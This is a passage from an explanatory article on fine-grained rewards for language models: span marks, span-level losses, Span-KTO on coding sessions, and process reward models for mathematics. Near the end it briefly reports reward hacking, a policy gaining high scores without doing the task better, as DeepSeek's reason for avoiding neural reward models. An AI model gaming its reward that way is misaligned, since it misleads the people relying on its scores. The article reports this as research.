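The choice of which tokens get less credit seems to matter. On the smallest model, reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate gave an average of 27.03%, compared with 31.70% for TACO in that test. Removing all credit from the suspicious tokens gave 29.13%, perhaps because some rare tokens are useful.

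TACO is well suited to stray words and broken formulas, but a token's probability does not reliably show whether it is correct. An improbable token may be right, and a policy that has learned the false claim that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in January may write it fluently, with a high probability for each token. TACO would then leave the sentence's credit unchanged.

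## Asking people to mark the faulty passage

A developer can ask the judge to highlight the error. For answer A, the judge would mark the third sentence as false, and training could penalise only that sentence. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) turned such marks into rewards for reinforcement learning. Later studies have used marks to guide rewrites and to train models without a reward model.

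### From marks to rewards

The developer first decides which kinds of error people should mark and how large a unit of text each mark covers. Wu and colleagues chose three kinds of error for a task in which a model had to answer factual questions from a few Wikipedia passages.

| Kind of error | Unit |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, divided at commas and semicolons |
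| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence |
| Missing information | Whole answer |

The researchers picked 15 crowdworkers from about 70 candidates and had them highlight the errors in one answer to each question. They then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The factuality model gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The relevance model does the same for each part of a sentence, and the completeness model gives the whole answer one score. In the training data, a sentence or part of a sentence generally counted as faulty if a highlight overlapped it at all, so the exact start and end of the highlight rarely mattered.

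When the policy writes an answer, it receives the reward for each unit at the unit's last token. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j w_k R_k(x, y, j)\,[t = T_{kj}] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$k$ runs over the kinds of error and $j$ over the units of that kind. $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the reward model's output for unit $j$, and $w_k$ is a weight the developer chooses. The square bracket equals 1 if $t$ is the unit's last token and 0 otherwise. The last term is the usual drift penalty.

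Wu and colleagues mostly used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose that the sentences of answer A contain no commas, that all of them are relevant, and that the answer's completeness score is 0.2. If the reward models make no mistakes, the rewards before the drift penalty are:

| Part of answer A | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
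| Each true sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.8 |
| Sentence 3, false | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| End of the answer | | | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The false sentence now has a lower reward than its neighbours. But every acceptable sentence adds to the total, so a longer answer can receive a higher reward. Even a true but irrelevant sentence adds 0.2, which is 0.5 for accuracy minus the 0.3 penalty. The weights therefore affect the length of the answers as well as their accuracy.

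### Results with local rewards

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue web text without toxic language. Instead of collecting new human marks, they scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with a widely used detector that other researchers had trained on millions of human ratings. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole text. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused.

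The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity among them. This maximum averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training on the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training on the sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, and the text was more fluent by an automatic measure.

The sentence rewards contain no extra information about which final text is best. If $T_j$ is the toxicity of the text up to the end of sentence $j$, the rewards for a text of $n$ sentences add up to

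$$(T_0 - T_1) + (T_1 - T_2) + \dots + (T_{n-1} - T_n) = T_0 - T_n$$

This total differs from the whole-text reward, $1 - T_n$, by the same amount for every continuation of the prompt. The change is therefore potential shaping, which leaves the best policy the same but can make it easier to find. With the whole-text reward, a toxic first sentence lowers the credit of a harmless second one unless the value model has allowed for it. With sentence rewards, the second sentence gets credit only for changes from that point on. The two runs also used different settings, including a weaker drift penalty for the sentence rewards, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of reward timing.

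For the factual questions, the researchers compared training on marks with training on ordinary comparisons from the same workers. The next table shows how the reward models themselves rated the answers.

| | Before training | Comparisons | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parts without a relevance error | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Sentences without a factual error | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| Completeness score | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

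These scores are biased toward the policy trained on marks, because it was trained with the same reward models that produced the scores. But people who checked 200 answers also found fewer errors of each kind in its output. They judged its answer more complete than the other policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. If the two policies were equally complete, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

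The evidence on overall quality is weaker. Across 200 answers, judges preferred the policy trained on marks in 61 cases (30.5%), preferred the policy trained on comparisons in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties (45%). Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Still, the policy trained on marks did at least as well on overall preference, even though the comparisons measured that preference directly.

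### The cost of marks and how well models predict them

Workers took about six minutes per question to give either kind of feedback. In that time, they either marked the errors in one answer or read four answers and judged all six pairs. Much of the time presumably went to reading the passages and checking the facts, which both tasks require.

The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on comparisons predicted only 57.2% of held-out verdicts, while the completeness model ranked 70.9% of its test pairs correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that an overall verdict on a long answer is more ambiguous and subjective than a judgment about one kind of error. They also report that workers agreed with each other more about each kind of error than about the comparisons.

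The two percentages come from different kinds of label, though. Workers gave the verdicts themselves, while a program produced the completeness labels by ranking answers on how well the source sentences they drew on matched those behind a worker's corrected answer. Computed labels are likely to be more regular than human choices, which may explain some of the 13.7-point difference.

The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but a model that never reported an error would have been right about 68% of the time, since 68% of the sentences in the training data had no error. The factuality model did best on false direct answers to the question, catching more than 80% of them.

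### Competition between the three rewards

The rewards for relevance and completeness conflicted. During training, the relevance reward rose quickly for the first 250 steps while the completeness reward fell, and then both trends reversed. Background information can make an answer more complete, but the relevance model often penalised it.

Wu and colleagues removed one reward model at a time to see what each contributed. Without the relevance model, the answers became 76% longer than with all three models, and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy tended to answer briefly and directly without using the passages, and the share of sentences free of factual errors fell from 82.5% to 64.0%.

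In a pairwise comparison, the judge decides how to weigh an irrelevant remark against missing information. Marks on the faulty passages show where the faults are but not how much each should count, so with separate rewards the developer has to decide that by choosing the weights. This can be useful, because different users want different answers. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a quarter, but it also reduced the share of sentences without a factual error from 81.6% to 76.0%.

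### Marks that guide a rewrite

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used annotators' marks to create better comparisons. The annotators read two answers to a demanding question about a document, such as a news article or a scientific paper. They highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list, then chose the better answer.

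The model that had written the answer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from first to last. The researchers paired each new version with the one before it and treated the new one as preferred. They obtained 1,303 such pairs from 277 marked answers. Because the two versions in a pair differ by one edit, the location of the change is known.

Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 passages, or roughly 80 words each, which is closer to a short paragraph than a phrase. The marks therefore narrowed down where a problem was but did not always isolate the wrong sentence.

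Annotating a pair of answers this way took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for just choosing the better answer. It took only 9% longer because the annotators had to read both answers closely in either case.

To compare the resulting models, people made 263 choices between the models' answers to 40 new questions. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

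| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 |
| Imitation of the fully rewritten answers | | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Sample of the single edits | 277 | 1620 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The lead of 169 points means that people would prefer the model trained on all the single edits to the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

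It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing where the errors are. The original answer and the full rewrite differ in several places, and the training signal does not distinguish between those differences. Yet training on pairs of the two reached a score of 1612, which is 147 of the 169 points gained. The remaining 22 points are well within the margin of error. Most of the gain may therefore come from comparing an answer with an improved version of itself, instead of with another random attempt that is better in some ways and worse in others.

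The marks may still have been essential for producing good rewrites, because the model knew which passages to change and why. The researchers could not tell, because they did not have the model rewrite its answers without marks or with only a general comment on the whole answer.

Training on ordinary comparisons started from the original model, whereas the other methods that used pairs started from a model that had first learned to imitate the full rewrites. That imitation did not raise the rating by itself, so the different start probably explains little. The loss also differed, but the researchers had tried several for each kind of data and kept the one that worked best on separate validation questions, which was DPO for ordinary comparisons. On the single edits, DPO could make the model's output break down completely. The two versions share most of their text, and DPO's loss depends only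 on the gap between their probabilities, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely.

### The same marks with and without their locations

Machine translation allows a more direct test, because professional translators have marked errors in many translations for an annual competition, highlighting each error and grading it as minor or major. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) trained models on these marks and compared the results with those of methods that used the same marks but ignored their locations.

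Their loss for a marked span is

$$-w \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens and $w$ is larger for more serious errors. The loss falls as the whole span becomes less likely, without requiring every token in it to become less likely.

In one of their examples, a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where "a blessing in adversity" would be right, and the model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". Suppose their probabilities are 0.20 and 0.99. If each token had its own loss of this kind, "dis" would contribute 0.22 and "guise" 4.6, so training would mainly discourage "guise". But the mistake was writing "dis", since "guise" naturally follows it. The loss for the whole span is only 0.22, and almost all of the resulting change falls on "dis", because the probability of a nearly certain token barely changes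 when the network's outputs change slightly.

The method applies the ordinary imitation loss to text before the first error. It ignores unmarked text after that error, since the improved model should rarely have to continue from that mistake.

For DPO, Zhang and colleagues added up the error penalties for each translation, then paired those with different totals. The table gives the results on an automatic error score, where lower is better.

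| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Imitation of all translations | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| DPO on total penalties | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| Marked spans | 2.94 | 4.09 |

Marking where the errors were clearly helped for German. For translation from Chinese, DPO matched the span method on this score but did much worse on a second automatic measure. The researchers also tested a version of their loss that penalised a whole translation if it contained any error. With human translations added to the training data, the span method clearly beat this version in German, scoring 2.88 against 3.16, but not in English, where the scores were 3.97 and 3.99.

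In German, the most helpful step beyond plain imitation was ignoring text after the first error, which lowered the score from 3.33 to 2.94. It had no such effect for translation from Chinese, and the researchers do not explain the difference. No people judged the new translations, and the models had only about 600 million parameters. Even so, this experiment is better evidence for the value of error locations than the rewriting experiment, because the competing methods trained on the same errors.

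### Disagreement about where the errors are

The main objection to marks is that people rarely highlight the same text. In CH-Wang and colleagues' data, agreement on exact spans was negligible, although agreement on which answer was better was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on the exact boundaries of errors.

Kappa needs a fixed list of items for everyone to label, and people who highlight freely create their own items. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, therefore measure overlap. Precision is the average share of each span from one annotator that the other's matching span covers, and recall is the same share for the other annotator's spans. The F1 score combines the two:

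$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the false sentence in answer A reads "In January the Earth is at its farthest from the Sun." One person highlights all 53 characters and another highlights only the eight letters of "farthest". The shorter mark lies within the longer one, so precision is 1, but recall is 8/53, or 0.15. The F1 score is 0.26, even though both people found the same error.

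Scores in this range are common in practice. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured how much professional translators agreed on errors in translated news. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) did the same for a broader set of translations. *Real-World Summarization* reports figures for crowdworkers who looked for errors in short hotel summaries.

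| Study | What counts as agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-World Summarization | Overlapping text, same kind of error | 0.11–0.20 |
| Real-World Summarization | Overlapping text | 0.28–0.34 |
| Riley and colleagues | Same characters, half credit if severity differs | 0.31–0.35 |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Same characters | 0.43 |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Spans that share at least one character | 0.51 |

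Different boundaries cannot explain all of this disagreement, because the last row counts two spans as a match if they share a single character, and the score is still only 0.51. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from errors that one person missed. When the translators in Riley and colleagues' study reviewed their own marks, they kept more than 80% of them unchanged but added 30% to 41% more. Agreement rose to as much as 0.39 when both sets of marks being compared had been reviewed, whether by the same translator or another one.

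CH-Wang and colleagues defend their data with a similar point. They had not asked annotators to mark every fault, so when only one person highlighted a passage, the others might still have agreed with the mark. This defence works for their method, which uses only the marked passages, but less well for a reward model that learns to treat unmarked sentences as correct. If the worker overlooks the false sentence in answer A, the model is trained on it as an example of a true sentence.

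Agreement is much higher on whether a given unit contains an error. In 300 answers that two workers marked, Wu and colleagues found that the workers agreed on 83% of sentence parts for relevance, 92% of sentences for factual errors and 85% of answers for completeness. They chose those units because of this higher agreement. Some of it is due to chance. For example, workers called 75% of the answers incomplete, so two people who applied that label at random at the same rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The observed 85% is 60% of the way from there to perfect agreement, which is respectable but still far from perfect.

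Larger units do not help when the marks are wrong. Only 24% of the crowdworkers who checked the hotel summaries passed two attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of 60 marks and found no error in slightly more than half. Many workers seem to have marked information as unsupported because they could not find it in a long source text. A developer who converted these marks into sentence labels would still penalise many correct sentences. The difference from Wu and colleagues' results suggests that selecting and monitoring workers carefully matters at least as much as the size of the unit.

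A second reviewer can remove some bad marks, but not all. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks among real ones to see whether translators would delete them. The translators left 13% of the planted marks unchanged in translations from Chinese and 25% in translations into German, and a few translators accounted for many of the marks left unchanged.

### Errors without a location

A judge cannot highlight what an answer leaves out, and omissions are common. Three quarters of the answers in Wu and colleagues' data lacked information that the source passages contained. The researchers had workers highlight the missing information in the passages instead, which works only when the task comes with a source text.

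Other projects record omissions for the whole answer. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared pairs of actions that an AI agent might take, such as two versions of a message. They recorded whether each action leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task required, and they wrote a reason for their preference. They could have highlighted a leak, but not an omission, because missing content has no passage to mark.

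Contradictions have the opposite problem, because they have two locations. If the judge knows the facts, they can mark the false statement. If the facts aren't known, as with two incompatible descriptions of a fictional character, the developer needs a rule for which statement to mark. Repetition raises the same difficulty, and Wu and colleagues had workers mark the later passage and note the earlier text it repeated.

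How well translators agree when marking errors depends on the kind of error. Almaghout and colleagues counted two marks as agreeing only if they overlapped and had the same error type. The F1 score was 0.36 for omissions, almost the same as for mistranslations, but 0.08 for inconsistencies. In a second dataset, with a simpler marking scheme, agreement on missing content was only 0.20.

Poor structure affects the whole answer. For example, an explanation may give its conclusion before the reader can follow it, even though every sentence would be fine in another order. Highlighting the entire text would give no more information than a whole-answer label. CH-Wang and colleagues handled such cases by also asking annotators what they liked or disliked about each answer as a whole. Any system that relies on marks needs some feedback of this kind, or it will train the policy to avoid only the faults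 that people can mark.

### Feedback on each request in a long coding session

Programmers who work with an AI coding assistant often indicate where it went wrong through their ordinary replies. They ask it to undo a change, report that a button still does not work, or move on to the next task. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team used such replies to train coding agents. The data came from 125,528 sessions in which its company's senior engineers used an assistant in their daily work.

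A language model, not the engineers, did the labelling. It read each engineer's reply and inferred whether it expressed a positive, neutral or negative view of what the assistant had just done. Excluding the opening request of each session, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A span here is the assistant's complete response to one request, which may include many edits and commands. Even an omission can be assigned to a span this large, because the engineer's complaint follows the response that left something out.

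The training method, Span-KTO, adapts an earlier method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad answers and so needs no pairs. For each span $S$, it calculates how much more likely the span has become since training began:

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the same quantity that DPO uses for a whole answer, apart from the factor $\beta$. The loss for the span is then

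$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_{+}\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the feedback was positive} \\ -\lambda_{-}\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if it was negative} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is a running average of $r$ over recent spans, $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences from $z$, and $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ set the importance of positive and negative spans. Training makes positive spans more likely than the average suggests and negative ones less likely. Because $\sigma$ levels off, a span that is already far from the average has little further effect. Neutral spans get the ordinary loss for imitation.

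The method divides a long session into requests, but it gives every token in a response the same credit, much as GRPO does within an answer. If an engineer complains that a page has no delete button, training also discourages the correct code in the same response.

The Qwen Team compared Span-KTO with imitation of all the sessions. Span-KTO raised the share of tasks solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. A simpler method, which imitated everything but weighted positive spans slightly more and negative ones slightly less, gained only one percentage point on SWE-bench Verified.

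The negative spans were useful in two ways. When the team gave them no weight in the simpler method, the average score over three coding benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%, so even responses that engineers had rejected contained something worth learning. In Span-KTO, performance improved as $\lambda_{-}$ rose from 0.3 to 1.0, so discouraging those responses also helped.

These results do not show how much dividing sessions into requests helped. Neither competing method made rejected responses less likely, so Span-KTO's lead may come mostly from learning what to avoid. The team also tried discarding entire sessions that had failed or that the engineer had abandoned. This gave no significant gain over plain imitation, but it also kept the model from learning from the failures. A direct test would apply the Span-KTO loss to whole sessions, with one label for each, and compare the result with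 training on separate requests.

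## Judging reasoning step by step

A step in a mathematical solution is much smaller than a response in a coding session. Language models usually write solutions as a series of short paragraphs, each with a calculation or deduction that a judge can mark right or wrong. A program can check the final answer separately, so researchers can also measure how often faulty reasoning leads to a right answer. Mathematics therefore became the main test case for process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer.

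*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a wrong step before a right answer. Someone goes out three times a day and changes face masks twice on each outing, and the question is how many masks they use in two days. A model correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that the person "goes out 6 face masks every day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12.

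Dividing a solution into steps takes some care. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model divide solutions again, because some had line breaks in the middle of a thought and others put several deductions in one paragraph. Steps after an error are also hard to judge. If a solution gives $x = 2$ instead of $x = 3$, the later algebra may be valid but use the wrong number. Researchers therefore usually ask only for the first faulty step.

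### Two experiments with human step labels

Uesato and colleagues trained two models to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One was trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and the other was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or one of two reward models selected one. The outcome reward model had learned from final answers. The process reward model had also learned from 1,560 solutions in which people marked the first major mistake.

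| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

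Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitation did, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty steps are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

The last two rows compare the two kinds of label most directly, and their results hardly differ. The outcome reward model seems to have learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on, which record whether the final answer was right, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, where bad steps are less likely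 to spoil the result.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released in 2023). People labelled each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a valid step that is a poor idea). The researchers used the labels only up to the first incorrect step, so the step labels add nothing to a single label for the whole solution when it is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is incorrect.

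The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A process reward model trained on it estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%.

To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and compared three ways of selecting one. The process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

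The two reward models had learned from different solutions, however. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the people labelling steps mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of these labels:

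- whether each step is correct, up to the first error
- whether the solution contains any error
- whether the final answer is right

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Labels for whether a solution contained any error came next, followed by labels based only on the final answer, which also count faulty reasoning as correct when it happens to reach the right result. The gap between the first two is good evidence that locating errors helps, because the same judge produced both kinds of label for the same solutions. But that judge was a neural network, and Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to select among finished solutions, not to train a policy.

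They also found that labelling convincing wrong solutions, instead of random ones, made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. A model continues a solution several times from the end of each step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known right answer. Suppose that eight continuations from each point give these results:

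| Text so far | Right answers out of 8 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 | 6 | 75% |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Steps 1 to 5 | 0 | 0% |

The chance of success falls sharply when step 4 is added, so the error is attributed to step 4. But the label depends on the labeling rule. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeeded, which is 0.125 for step 4. A hard label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so step 4 is labeled correct and step 5 becomes the first step labeled faulty.

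Math-Shepherd trained a process reward model on about 440,000 solutions with hard labels, then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, with a reward at the end of every step. Accuracy on MATH, the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues also used, rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the model received one reward for the whole solution. On GSM8K, accuracy was 84.1% with step rewards and 81.8% with one reward per solution.

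Sampling also takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations if the model writes eight from each step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, needs fewer continuations because it uses a binary search. Each test halves the range of steps that could contain the first error, so ten steps need at most four tests, or 32 continuations. The search assumes that if every continuation from one step fails, continuations from later steps will fail too.

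Sampled labels can mark a wrong step as correct or a correct step as wrong. Suppose step 3 is wrong, but the sampling model repairs the error in 20% of its continuations. With eight continuations, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds and the hard rule marks the step as correct. Now suppose every step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 25% of continuations succeed. All eight will fail 10% of the time, so over five such steps there is a 41% chance that the rule marks at least one as wrong. Sampling more continuations makes the rule less likely to reject a correct step, but more likely to accept an error that the sampling model can repair.

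In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared sampled labels with expert ones and found that some placed the error too early and others too late. Labels that were too early came mostly from problems the sampling model rarely solved. With a more capable sampler, labels that were too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, and they tended to be close to the true error.

Their remedy takes faulty solutions mainly from problems the sampler usually solves. It also gives soft labels to the two steps before the apparent error. Each label is the step's share of successes divided by the sampler's success rate on the whole problem. If the sampler solves the problem in the example 80% of the time, step 3 gets $0.75 / 0.8 = 0.94$ and step 4 gets $0.125 / 0.8 = 0.16$. Step 4's label is then close to that of a faulty step, although the hard rule would have marked the step correct.

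### A step's value and its correctness

Even unlimited continuations would measure only the step's value, the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) prove that, under an ideal policy, value tracks correctness. It rises with each correct step and falls with each wrong one, with a large gap between the two kinds. Such a policy nearly always follows a correct step with another correct step, and it succeeds more often from correct steps than from wrong ones.

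For example, suppose a strong policy writes a correct step 4 in 95% of cases. It then reaches the right answer 90% of the time if step 4 is correct and 10% if it is wrong. The value after step 3 is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

A correct step 4 raises the chance of success to 0.90, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.10, a drop that is easy to detect. A weak policy might get step 4 right only half the time, then succeed in 30% of cases after a correct step and 20% after a wrong one. Its chance of success is 0.25 after step 3 and falls to 0.20 after a wrong step 4. In eight continuations, the expected number of successes falls from 2 to 1.6, a difference that sampling noise would hide.

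Because value depends on how the policy usually continues, a correct step can have a low value if it leads to an approach the policy cannot finish. An arithmetic slip in a quantity that the solution never uses again is wrong but does not lower the value. Value helps decide whether to continue an attempt, but finding where the reasoning fails requires checking whether each step is correct.

The distinction affects how to combine step scores. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, explain that multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct, but not if each is a value, the chance of reaching a right answer from that point. If the value is 0.75 after each of five steps, the product is 0.24, although the chance of a right answer is still 0.75. For reward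 models trained on sampled labels, they got better results by using only the last step's score.

### Finding the first faulty step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model being tested must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

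People with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labeled the solutions, using reference solutions to help them. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts on each solution and required at least three to agree on the same step. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8%.

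The labels show that a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems. Among solutions with right answers, a faulty step appeared in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

The score for each problem set is calculated with the same F1 formula as in the studies of marked spans, but from two accuracies instead of precision and recall. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the model identifies the step with the first error, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A model that never reports an error scores zero. A small Qwen model trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions and passed 86.1% of the sound ones, for an F1 score of 44.3.

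Fan, Cong and colleagues published a broad comparison in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). The table gives some of their scores, averaged over the four problem sets. TIPS is their own method.

| Model | Labels used to train it for this task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | None, only a prompt | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Whole solutions | 85.2 |
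| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, only a prompt | 79.4 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | None, only a prompt | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled steps, checked by a language model | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sampled steps (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model not built for this task, scores highest. Zheng and colleagues say such models do well because they write out their reasoning before judging each step, whereas an ordinary process reward model must produce its scores in a single pass. The comparison leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so the current best score is probably higher.

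### The Qwen team's findings on noisy labels

Zhang and colleagues began with sampled labels, but the results were disappointing. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of label and tested each version on finding errors, using ProcessBench, and on choosing the best of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers selected | ProcessBench F1 |
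|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so the better error detection in the second row comes from the labels. The model trained on human labels did best with less than a third of the data, although those labels covered different solutions. The model trained on sampled labels also marked 46% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions as containing errors, which would be expected if the sampler often failed after sound steps.

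The three versions ranked in the opposite order at selecting solutions, and none beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The differences are small, but they show that success in selecting answers is poor evidence that a model can find errors. The selection test counts a solution with the right answer as a success even if its reasoning is faulty, so a reward model may lose points for rejecting such solutions. Some published process reward models had in effect become outcome models. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer.

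To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the sampled labels and a language model's judgment agreed on where the error was. In a first test, this filter removed about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels. They then applied the filter to a larger dataset to train the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models.

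These models improved most on the hardest cases, in which a solution has a right answer but a faulty step. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of them, one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%, and the largest filtered model located it in 64.5%.

Good step labels still seem to matter for models that score each step directly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a method whose model scored higher on ProcessBench than others trained under the same conditions. But the Qwen model, which was trained with far more step labels, still scored higher overall, and a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

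### Why DeepSeek did not use process rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model without any step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model's first version, R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO, using simple rules to check the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to get high scores without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the training process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, reports that DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning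 and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

The difficulty of defining and judging steps is specific to process rewards, but reward hacking can affect other reward models too. DeepSeek rejected neural outcome models because of reward hacking. It did use reward models trained on preferences for general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to the same problem.

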